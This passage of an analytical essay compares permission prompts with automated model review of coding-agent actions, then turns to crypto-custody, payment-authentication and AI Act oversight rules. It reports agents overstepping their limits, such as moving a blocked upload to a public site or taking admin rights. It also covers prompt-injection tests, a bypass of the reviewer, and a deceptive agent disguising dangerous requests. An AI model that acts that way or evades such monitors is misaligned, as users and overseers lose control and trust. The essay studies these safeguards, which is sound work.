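| Tired user | 5 s | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 278 | $17,000 |
| One-second click | 1 s | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | 20 | $1,200 |
| Prompt breaks concentration | 30 s | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | 613 | $37,000 |
| Careful reading | 30 s | 1 in 10,000 | 75% | 111 | $6,700 |

The share of dangerous requests matters most and is the least certain. If 0.8% of requests are irreversible, as among the agents that Anthropic's customers built, then a share of 1 in 10,000 means that about one irreversible action in 80 is dangerous. That share could easily be ten times too high or too low.

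Reading prompts carefully takes 208 hours a year and stops 1.9 incidents, while skimming takes 35 hours and stops 0.34, so the cost per incident stopped is almost the same. Each extra incident stopped by reading carefully costs about $6,800. Someone who would lose $10,000 in an incident is therefore better off reading every prompt carefully, and someone who would lose $3,000 is better off not bothering with prompts at all. Skimming is the best of the three options only if an incident costs between about $6,100 and $6,800, yet many users seem to skim.

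The calculation includes only the user's time, but time is also lost while an agent waits for an answer. Vorwerck describes a Nuro agent that worked from 10pm to 5am and had three proposed code changes ready by morning. If it had needed approval at 10:05pm, the engineer would have lost the whole night's work. Among companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, users of automated review produce about 25% more proposed code changes than other users. This may be because more productive developers adopted it first. But if even a fifth of the difference came from fewer interruptions, someone who uses the tool for 1,000 hours a year would gain about 50 hours, more than the 35 hours of answering prompts.

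Under the same assumptions, automated review would wrongly block 100 actions a year. If each wrong block took a minute of the user's time, the total would be 1.7 hours a year. At the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the review would stop 2.2 incidents a year, so the user would spend about 45 minutes per incident stopped.

### What the choices imply about tolerated cost

A developer who switches from prompts to bypass mode saves 35 hours, worth about $2,100, but accepts the incidents that the prompts would have stopped. If they know they would catch only 13.6% of dangerous requests, switching makes sense as long as an incident would cost them less than $6,100. If they believe they would catch every one, they expect switching to allow 2.5 more incidents a year, so it makes sense only if each would cost them less than about $830. Developers who weighed this tradeoff before switching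 must therefore expect an incident to cost less than a limit between those two figures, depending on how many dangerous requests they think they would catch.

The limit applies only to the developer's own share of the damage. A developer who would bear 5% of a $50,000 leak of client data would lose $2,500. If they knew their true catch rate, they could therefore sensibly choose bypass mode while the client would want the prompts. This may be why Nuro wouldn't allow an option its engineers had good reason to want.

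Keeping the prompts is weaker evidence for a lower limit, because manual approval was the default in June 2026 and many people who kept it may never have made a choice.

Choosing bypass mode over automated review implies a much tighter limit on the damage a user expects from an incident. In this example, automated review costs about $100 a year and stops 2.2 incidents, so it pays for itself if an incident would cost more than $45. If the check also adds two seconds to each action and the user sits waiting for it, the limit rises to about $420. Few people with work files on their laptop can expect so little damage from a dangerous command, so most of those who ran an agent on such a laptop in bypass mode probably didn't know about automated review, didn't trust it or couldn't use it on their account.

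## What changed when automated review became the default in coding agents?

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions. Before then, users had to find it and turn it on. Claude Code kept any setting users had already chosen, so the change mainly affected people who had been answering permission prompts and had never chosen another setting.

### How Claude Code decides what to review

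Anthropic calls its version of automated review auto mode. For each action the agent proposes, Claude Code works through a fixed order and stops at the first step that applies, according to Anthropic:

1. If one of the user's own rules covers the action, the rule normally decides.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review, apart from a few protected files.
3. Nearly everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model.
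4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and carries on without it.

Claude Code sends the reviewing model the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's proposed actions. It leaves out the agent's own explanations and the contents of any files or web pages the agent has read. Anthropic explains that the agent's explanations might persuade the reviewing model to make a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page might influence it directly. When Anthropic tried adding the omitted material, the model got worse at catching overreach. Sending only the actions produced the fewest misses, but the model then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

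The reviewing model receives so little that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named a job, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. When the agent runs a script that was already in the project, the model receives only the command, not the script's contents. Claude Code partly compensates with a separate check that scans incoming files and web pages for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks whether any exists and passes the result to the reviewing model.

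The default rules block downloading and running code, sending sensitive data elsewhere, deploying to live systems and deleting cloud storage in bulk, among other things. They allow installing packages that the project already lists. The rules have changed since the preview. In March they blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch, which they now allow. Other rules have become stricter, including one against requesting a cloud machine's own credentials. A test from the spring therefore measured a somewhat different reviewer from today's.

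Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to push, the reviewing model should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only in the transcript, which Claude Code condenses when it gets long, so the ban can be lost. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

### What happens after a block

When an action is blocked, Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another case, the agent needed read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control.

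Permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. Random errors would rarely trigger either limit. At the 0.4% rate of wrong blocks in Anthropic's internal test, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sequences of three actions, and twenty would take about 5,000 actions. But wrong blocks probably cluster, because an agent that can't deploy one way will try another. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the model lacks information about the user's systems.

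In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached a limit, because there was nobody to prompt. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This prevents false alarms from ending long jobs, but it also gives an agent that keeps trying dangerous actions more chances to find one the reviewing model misses.

In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends user rules that allow any shell command or any program in a language such as Python, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. The user's rules apply before the reviewing model, so these broad rules would let the agent skip review for the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of risky rules will always be incomplete.

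### From optional preview to default

When auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team accounts, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it only in isolated environments. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging those customers for the text the reviewing model processes. In late October it began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

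Large organisations had longer to prepare. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through a cloud provider, so that administrators could review the change. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed auto mode as the starting mode on three plans on 26 August and on every plan by 12 November. Administrators can still turn it off. Unattended runs start with manual approval, as do sessions in organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

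Users who had already chosen bypass mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. These users have the most to gain from a reviewer. If 25 of every 100 dangerous commands came up in bypass mode, in line with the share of sessions that started there in June, and the other 75 came up in sessions with prompts, the catch rates from Anthropic's test of 1,053 people imply that prompts would stop about 10 of the 100. Moving only the prompt users to auto mode would stop about 67, and 25 of the 33 that still got through would come from bypass users. This calculation is generous to auto mode, because the catch rates come from one company's test.

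There seem to be no public figures for how many users kept the new default. The nearest evidence is about the makers' own staff. An Anthropic employee told Willison that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that at OpenAI, automated review accounts for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processes. Measuring by text gives extra weight to long jobs, which people are most likely to leave unattended.

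Even a high retention rate would be hard to interpret. Unlike GitHub's 2FA requirement, which added work for users, auto mode removes work for anyone who had been answering prompts, so those users would stay whether out of inertia or after careful weighing. The share of bypass users who say yes to the one-time question would be more informative, because they would be giving up some speed for safety.

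### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's best evidence from real use compares flagged sessions. Among them, serious unrequested harm was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The sessions came only from accounts that let the company use their data. The comparison also depends heavily on how often Anthropic's systems flag each kind of session, which Anthropic didn't report. The flag rates in this table are invented.

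| | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged equally often | Auto mode, flagged more often |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 24 | 63 |

If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have made no difference to the harm per session. That could happen if auto mode sessions run longer, or if a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged. But if the reviewing model stops trouble early and fewer sessions get flagged, the percentages understate auto mode's advantage.

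The 25% difference in proposed code changes between auto mode users and others doesn't come from a controlled comparison either. Anthropic could get a better estimate from the staggered rollout by comparing how much output changed over the same weeks in Team accounts, which got the default in August, and Enterprise accounts, which got it later. If output rose 10% in Team accounts and 6% in Enterprise accounts, the default would explain about 4 points. The same method would work for harmful incidents. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published either comparison.

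Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it sells models for long unattended jobs and its announcement presents auto mode as a way to make those jobs more practical. It also chose every measure on which it reports that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review". The figures may still be right, and a default that caused repeated disasters would hurt Anthropic too, but its interest and its choice of measures are reasons to look closely at what outsiders found.

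### Tests that Anthropic commissioned

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the reviewing model, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the model more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never been able to access. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

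Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That may slightly overstate the improvement, because Anthropic had worked on the shared attacks. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version would miss about 8% of them (half of the 12% the old version missed, plus 2% of the 88% it caught). Still, most of the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't prepared for. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, so these aren't miss rates for ordinary use.

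A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested how often hidden instructions could make an agent do something irreversible and harmful. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
| :--- | ---: |
| Three Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models in bypass mode, on average | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automated review | 5.83% |
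| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero attack success rate is a good result for the Claude models but weak evidence for auto mode, because the same attacks almost never succeeded without it. The Codex results are clearer evidence that a reviewer can help, since attack success fell by about 70%. They may be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test. The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser tools.

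Zero successful attacks in 720 runs is a less precise result than it sounds, because ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent tests. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. A fixed set of attacks also can't show how well auto mode withstands attacks designed for it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August the researcher Rehberger got past it in three or four of every five tries. With so few tries, the true success rate of these attacks could be anywhere from about 15% to over 95%, but it is clearly not zero.

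### Tests that Anthropic didn't commission

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks designed to be difficult. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the preview on 128 requests to manage software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but not which files or servers the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the reviewing model, because they were edits to project files. Of the 160 it did review, the model missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

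Anthropic exempts project edits from automated review because developers can review them through version control. But some project files describe the state of live systems, and agents edited those files when the usual command wasn't available. On clean-up tasks the miss rate reached 92.9%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They didn't test people on the same requests, so their results don't show whether permission prompts would have done better.

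*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to do the job causes harm. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode, about a quarter less than the 19.7% with no approval step. It also completed fewer tasks safely under auto mode (44.0%, compared with 57.4%), partly because it more often stopped or declined. However, the study used another company's agent model and a substitute reviewing model. It also ran the tasks with no approval step in a different program, which may explain some of the gap. These results are better evidence about the design than about the product people use.

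The design's main difficulty is that a command's text may not reveal its effect. `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but in a project with different build instructions it could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which one of the project's own tools did hidden damage. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them under auto mode, compared with 71.6% without any approval. This supports Willison's doubt that a reviewer can spot a harmful package behind an ordinary-looking command.

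Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a disposable environment with no network access, then shows a reviewing model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second, while blocking only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Approval typically took about three seconds, roughly as long as when the reviewing model wasn't shown the changes. But the researchers built both Caper and the second set of tasks, and they didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the environment, such as an email.

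### What Codex and Copilot do by default

OpenAI chose a different default for Codex, where the user still decides whether the agent may leave its sandbox. Users can hand those decisions to a reviewing model, but in the desktop app they must first enable that option in settings and then select it, according to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions.

In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no decision. The reviewing model approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720. The reviewing model refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. The figure in Anthropic's test was 89%, but the cases were different, so the similarity shows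 little.

Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison partly because most of the harms they tested would happen inside Codex's sandbox and never reach its reviewing model.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has offered "assisted permissions" since 26 October 2026. According to GitHub (2026), once a user selects this setting, a model approves requests that are clearly safe and passes the rest to the user.

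| Agent | Who reviews by default | What a reviewing model checks, if on | If the model doesn't approve |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | A model | Most actions except reads and project edits | The agent looks for another way |
| Codex | The user | Requests to leave the sandbox | The agent looks for another way |
| Copilot | The user | Requests to run commands, reach files or open web addresses | The user decides |

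Copilot's version passes doubtful cases to a person, but in Yan's experiment people approved 46% of the overreaching actions that a model had passed to them. Claude Code's version doesn't depend on a tired person's judgement, but when the model wrongly blocks an action, the user has to notice and override it.

### One reviewer for everyone

Permission prompts spread decisions over many people, who make different mistakes. With a common default, the same model applies much the same rules for nearly everyone, so an attack that gets past it once may get past it everywhere. Suppose 100,000 developers each face the same 100 dangerous commands. If they decide independently, a given command may get past some of them and not others, whereas a shared model that gives everyone the same answer would either block it for all 100,000 or let it through for all of them.

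| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Developers harmed by the worst command | Harmful approvals over all 100 commands |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Inattentive users | 13.6% | About 86,400 | 8.64 million |
| Careful users | 75% | About 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| One shared model | 89% | 100,000 | 1.1 million |

The shared model does the least damage overall. Its worst case is four times as bad as the worst case for careful users, but only slightly worse than for inattentive users, who nearly all fail at the same time. The objection is therefore strongest if people read their prompts, and the evidence suggests that most don't.

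The table leaves out another advantage of independent decisions. When 13.6% of 100,000 people refuse a command, 13,600 people have noticed something wrong, and a few will probably report it within hours. If a shared model lets the command through, nobody gets a prompt, and people may not learn of the problem until the damage is done. A mass failure may also be worse than the same number of separate failures, because the people who repair the damage are all busy at once.

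But a shared reviewer is much easier to fix than the inattention of 100,000 people. After Apollo's test, Anthropic could improve the model for every user at once. The scan for hidden instructions and the agent's own training also provide protection before the reviewer does, and a sandbox limits the damage if all three fail. These layers aren't fully independent, because Anthropic builds both the agent and the default reviewing model, which may share blind spots. Users can choose a different reviewing model, but few probably will.

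An outage is a less dangerous kind of shared failure. If Claude Code gets no verdict on an action that needs one, it refuses the action, which interrupts users' work but keeps them protected. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off remotely, and new sessions then start with manual approval. Many people would then have to judge prompts again after months without practice.

Someone has to notice a failure before it can be fixed, and that would be hardest if an agent were deliberately hiding its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent might make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Codex's reviewing model doesn't check.

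## Did regulation move people to safer choices?

Anthropic could change the default in Claude Code because it makes the product. Governments don't run the exchanges, banks or AI companies, so they mostly order those companies to change how they operate. This can make customers safer even if they don't change their own behaviour. To find out whether a rule also changed what people choose, researchers need data on behaviour from before and after the rule, which is scarce.

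### Japan's rules after Mt. Gox and Coincheck

The failure of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, helped make Japan one of the first countries to regulate exchanges. The Financial Services Agency's *Report by the Working Group on Crypto-asset Systems* (2025) describes the main steps. Since April 2017, exchanges have had to register, check customers' identities and keep customers' assets separate from their own. In 2018, thieves took coins worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange. Since May 2020, exchanges have also had to keep customers' coins mainly in cold wallets.

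*Six reasons why FTX Japan survived while the rest of FTX burned* (2022), a post on the finance blog Moneyness, explains how Japan's rules work together. If an exchange's customers own 1,000 bitcoin, the exchange must keep at least 950 in cold wallets. It can keep the other 50 in hot wallets to pay withdrawals, but it must then hold 50 bitcoin of its own in a separate cold wallet to replace the customers' coins if thieves empty the hot wallets. A trust company holds customers' cash, an accountant checks the arrangements every year, and customers come ahead of general creditors in a bankruptcy.

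Apart from the identity checks, all of these duties fall on the exchange, so customers get the same protection whether or not they have heard of a cold wallet.

### How FTX Japan's customers fared

FTX bought a Japanese exchange in early 2022 and renamed it FTX Japan. When the group collapsed that November, Japan's Financial Services Agency suspended FTX Japan's business and ordered it to keep its assets in the country (*Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc*, 2022). FTX Japan (2024) reports that it reopened withdrawals on 21 February 2023, 101 days after the bankruptcy filing, and that customers could withdraw their full balances. The Crypto Council for Innovation's *What Japan Could Teach the U.S. and the World About Regulating Crypto* credits Japan's rules for this, and notes that it was still unclear when FTX's other customers would be repaid, or how much.

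FTX's American customers waited much longer. SolanaFloor's *FTX Recovery Trust to Distribute $2.2B in Fourth Payout* reports that the March 2026 payment brought them to 100% of their claims. Those claims were set in dollars at November 2022 prices, so full repayment for one bitcoin would buy about a fifth of one at the price four years later. A customer with one bitcoin at FTX Japan could withdraw the whole coin in February 2023.

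The rules may not fully explain this striking difference. Blockhead's *Bitflyer Takes Over FTX's Japanese Unit in Multi-Billion Yen Deal* (2024) describes FTX Japan as a separate company that was reportedly solvent, and a company that owns more than it owes can repay its customers under any country's law. FTX Japan may have stayed solvent because the rules made it hard for the founder to take customers' money, or because FTX had owned it for less than a year. We can't separate these explanations using one company's survival.

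Two details also weaken the case for crediting the cold-wallet rule. At an expert forum, BGIN's *Block11 Lessons from FTX Collapse and New Capital Risk Framework*, a participant warned that FTX staff outside Japan might have controlled the backup key to the wallet holding Japanese customers' coins, which would have let them empty it. The order to keep assets in Japan came under securities law, which covered FTX Japan because it had a second registration as a financial instruments business. Japan's crypto law gained the same power only through an amendment in June 2025, so in 2022 the regulator could not have given that order to an exchange with only a crypto registration.

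The Japan Times (2023) quoted the head of a stablecoin company who thought it was too early to praise the rules before customers got their money back. Customers have since got it back. The rules probably helped, because separate accounts make it easier to tell who owns which coins and harder to divert them unnoticed, but nobody seems to have estimated how much.

### Stolen coins and departing exchanges

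Japan's rules haven't stopped theft. In May 2024, the exchange DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 of its customers' bitcoin, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025), a legal guide. A reserve equal to 5% of customers' coins would cover a loss of that size only at an exchange holding more than 90,000 customer bitcoin. DMM's customers got their coins back because other companies in its group paid for replacements.

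The working group concluded that cold wallets alone no longer guarantee safety. It proposed that exchanges set money aside to cover thefts from cold wallets too, perhaps partly through insurance, and that regulation extend to the companies that supply their wallet software. In April 2026, Japan's cabinet approved a bill to move crypto under securities law. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, expects enforcement to begin in 2027.

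Strict rules can also leave customers with fewer exchanges to choose from. Axios' *How Japan handles crypto exchanges differently* (2023) suggests that the cost of complying might be why the American exchanges Kraken and Coinbase left Japan. Both were also cutting staff after a fall in crypto prices, so they might have left anyway.

### MiCA's custody duties

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges since 30 December 2024. A company that holds customers' coins must keep them legally and operationally separate from its own, so that its creditors can't claim them if it fails. It can't use them for its own account, and it must compensate customers for losses it is responsible for. MiCA caps that compensation at the coin's market value when the loss occurred, so it may not be enough to buy a replacement if the price has risen since, as with a bankruptcy claim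 fixed in dollars.

Crypto companies already operating under national law could continue without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026 at the latest, and some countries set earlier deadlines. After that, an unlicensed exchange had to stop serving EU customers, who then had to move to a licensed exchange, take their coins into self-custody, or sell. Comparing them with similar customers of exchanges that already had a licence would show what people do when they can't stay with their exchange. There seem to be no published figures on what the displaced customers chose.

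### The current US position

The US has no general federal equivalent. Exchanges there operate mostly under state money-transmitter laws, and Moneyness notes that Florida, Pennsylvania and Georgia are among the states that don't require them to keep customers' funds in trust. Since 2025, the SEC has withdrawn accounting guidance that made it expensive for banks to hold customers' coins, which may give customers more companies to choose from. Congress has also passed a law, due to take effect by January 2027, that will require companies holding stablecoins for customers to treat them as the customers' property. The law doesn't cover bitcoin, and a bill that would do the same for other coins was still pending in June 2026.

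If Congress does pass it, the SEC survey by Carman and colleagues would be a good starting point for an evaluation. The survey invites the same 7,500 people every quarter, and 23.9% of respondents who had traded crypto in the past year had used a self-hosted wallet. Later rounds could show whether the same people moved their coins after the law changed. Survey answers about wallets are unreliable, though, and a rise in prices at the same time could easily hide the law's effect.

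### Safer exchanges give people less reason to leave

Rules like Japan's and MiCA's make exchange custody safer, which weakens the case for self-custody. In the earlier example, the owner with $50,000 of coins was right to leave an exchange with a 2% yearly chance of failure. If regulation cut that chance to 0.6%, the same owner should stay. Some users surveyed by Liu and colleagues trusted exchanges more after FTX because they expected this kind of oversight.

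That can be a good result. Japan's domestic exchanges had more than 13 million accounts in October 2025, and over 80% of individual accounts held less than 100,000 yen, or about $650. For sums that small, a hardware wallet is rarely worth the trouble. The working group noted that individuals mainly use wallets provided by domestic exchanges. But without comparable figures from before 2017, we can't tell whether the rules kept them there or they would have stayed anyway.

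Some rules also make it harder to switch to self-custody. For transfers of more than €1,000 to a customer's own wallet, EU exchanges have to check that the customer controls it, for example by having them sign a message with its key. The Financial Services Agency's working group wants Japanese exchanges to warn people before such transfers, ask what they are for, and impose a waiting period before sending coins to a newly added wallet. These measures are meant to stop fraudsters who talk victims into sending them coins, and a delay may well save some people's money. But it would also slow down customers who want to move their coins to a new hardware wallet.

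### Payments with and without strong customer authentication

In payments, the EU went further and changed what customers themselves must do. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication, a form of 2FA. Payers must give two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to send more money or pay someone else.

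Banks and other payment companies can skip the check in certain cases, such as contactless payments in shops or online payments they judge to be low-risk. A company that does so takes on liability for unauthorised payments, which gives it a reason to weigh its customers' convenience against the risk.

The latest figures are in the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) was twice as high without authentication as with it. When the shop's payment company was outside the area, the rate without authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

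Those ratios combine very different kinds of payment. Most unauthenticated payments in shops are contactless, and contactless fraud is close to zero. Fraud is much more common online:

| Card payments | Fraud as a share of value |
| :--- | ---: |
| All in-person payments, 2024 | 0.007% |
| All online and other remote payments, 2024 | 0.091% |
| Remote, unauthenticated because the company judged them low-risk, second half of 2024 | 0.08% |
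| Remote, unauthenticated because the merchant started them under an earlier agreement, second half of 2024 | 0.12% |
| Remote, unauthenticated and reported as outside the rule, second half of 2024 | 0.16% |

The gap is wider for remote card payments alone. According to Payments Industry Intelligence's *A deep dive into payment fraud in the EU*, an earlier edition of the report put fraud on these payments in the first half of 2023 at 0.017% with authentication and at least 0.108% without it. The rate without authentication was at least six times as high, compared with twice as high for all card payments.

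### How much of the difference the rule caused

The EBA (2025) says the authentication requirement has contributed to reducing fraud. That is probably true for cards, but comparing payments with and without authentication can't prove it, because companies decide which payments to authenticate. Among credit transfers, the authenticated payments have the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB attribute this to companies authenticating the larger and riskier transfers and exempting safe ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. The same selection must affect the card figures to some extent. If companies exempt the safest card payments, the ratios understate the benefit of authentication.

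The regulators' other main evidence is that card fraud was about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require authentication. But payments leaving the area differ from those within it in many ways, and fraudsters may have switched to them because the area became harder to attack. In that case, some of the gap is fraud that the rule displaced rather than prevented. NoCash's *Payment fraud reported by the industry across the EEA amounted to €4.3bn* (2024), which reproduces the announcement of the previous edition of the regulators' report, gives a ratio of ten. The rule hadn't changed between the two editions, so something else must have changed the ratio.

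Revisions to the data may explain part of that. The 2024 edition put total fraud in 2022 at €4.3 billion, and the 2025 edition puts it at €3.4 billion. This is why the regulators warn against comparing editions.

Their joint figures are also complete only from 2022, after the requirement had begun, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. An older ECB series on card fraud covers the change, and fraud fell in 2021, when many countries began enforcing the rule for online payments. But the pandemic was also changing online shopping quickly in those years. Countries enforced the rule at different times, so researchers could compare the same months in a country that had started and one that hadn't. That would be much better evidence than either ratio.

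None of this shows that payers became more careful. The share of card payments with authentication rose only from 38% to 40% by number between 2022 and 2024, and it depends mostly on companies' decisions. Payers do control one exemption. They can authenticate once to put a recipient on a list of trusted payees, and later payments to that recipient can then go through without authentication. This is much like telling a coding agent not to ask again. Transfers under this exemption had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers in general, which suggests that people don't always choose well whom to trust.

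### Payments that customers authorise by mistake

Authentication shows that the right person approved a payment, but that person may have been tricked. In 2024, manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers, up from 65% a year earlier. A caller posing as the bank's fraud team, for example, might persuade someone to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer gives both proofs, so the payment passes the check.

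Fraudulent credit transfers rose 24% in value in 2024, to €2.5 billion. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion, but the total value of payments also grew, so fraud's share stayed at about 0.002%. The rising totals therefore don't show that the rule failed, though they do suggest that fraudsters have turned to a weakness that stronger proof of identity can't fix.

Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. Regulators attribute the 85% mainly to the spread of scams. A bank that skips authentication bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, but a customer who authenticates a payment to a scammer usually bears the loss themselves. Banks therefore have a stronger incentive to ask for approval than to make sure customers understand what they are approving.

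### Abandoned payments

Some shoppers give up when a payment page asks for a code. The regulators' reports count only completed payments, and there seems to be no official EU figure for these lost sales. Estimates tend to come from companies that sell payment services, which have an interest in making the problem look large.

The fraud figures give a rough idea of how many abandoned payments would be too many. If authentication caused the whole difference between fraud rates of 0.108% and 0.017%, it would prevent about nine cents of fraud on a €100 online purchase. If the shop makes €10 on such a sale, authentication loses more than it saves when it causes shoppers to abandon more than about 0.9% of purchases. If shoppers later complete half of those purchases, the limit doubles to about 1.8%.

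An authentication check that takes ten seconds uses nearly six cents of a shopper's time, valued at €20 an hour. That is more than the fraud it prevents on any purchase below about €60, so exempting small payments makes sense by this calculation. The calculation leaves out the time victims spend sorting out a theft and any extra fraud that would follow if thieves knew nobody was checking, both of which favour authentication.

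### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

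These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. On that timetable, no company has had to comply yet, so nobody can yet evaluate their effect on how people supervise AI.

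Even when the duties apply, they won't cover most of the choices that users of AI agents make today. A coding agent that fixes a bug in a web application would not normally be high-risk. The Act also doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so it places no oversight duty on a person who runs an agent unsupervised on their own laptop. Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, though the law did not require it to.

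### When a prompt satisfies the rule

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to screen job applicants. The agent proposes 1,000 rejections a day, 50 of them wrong, and a trained employee has to confirm each one. That leaves 27 seconds per applicant in a 7.5-hour day. The company can show a regulator the confirmation prompt, the training certificate and the button that stops the system, but if the employee catches as few mistakes as the testers in Anthropic's coding study (13.6%), about 43 of the 50 applicants would still be wrongly rejected.

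Article 14 requires more than this. It says oversight must be effective and mentions automation bias, so a company that relied on a bare prompt could be breaking the law. That would be hard to prove, because a record of 1,000 clicks looks the same whether or not the employee read the applications. A regulator could time the clicks, but an employee can also wait 27 seconds and approve without reading.

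Requiring human approval could even make people less safe if companies kept the prompts and dropped better checks. Article 14 calls for oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, not for approval of every action. That seems to leave room for a model that blocks most bad actions and a person who deals with the few hard cases. How much room will depend on the standards and on how regulators read them. Until that is settled, a cautious legal department may prefer a prompt for everything, because a signed approval is easy to show after something goes wrong.

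Approval can also shift the blame to the person who gave it, as it does in payments. An employee who confirmed a wrongful rejection, or a developer who clicked "yes" to a command that deleted a database, is easy to blame even if the design made a careful check almost impossible. PSD2 makes a payment company liable when it leaves out a check. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for breaking its oversight duties, but no matching rule makes it compensate people because its check was too weak to work.
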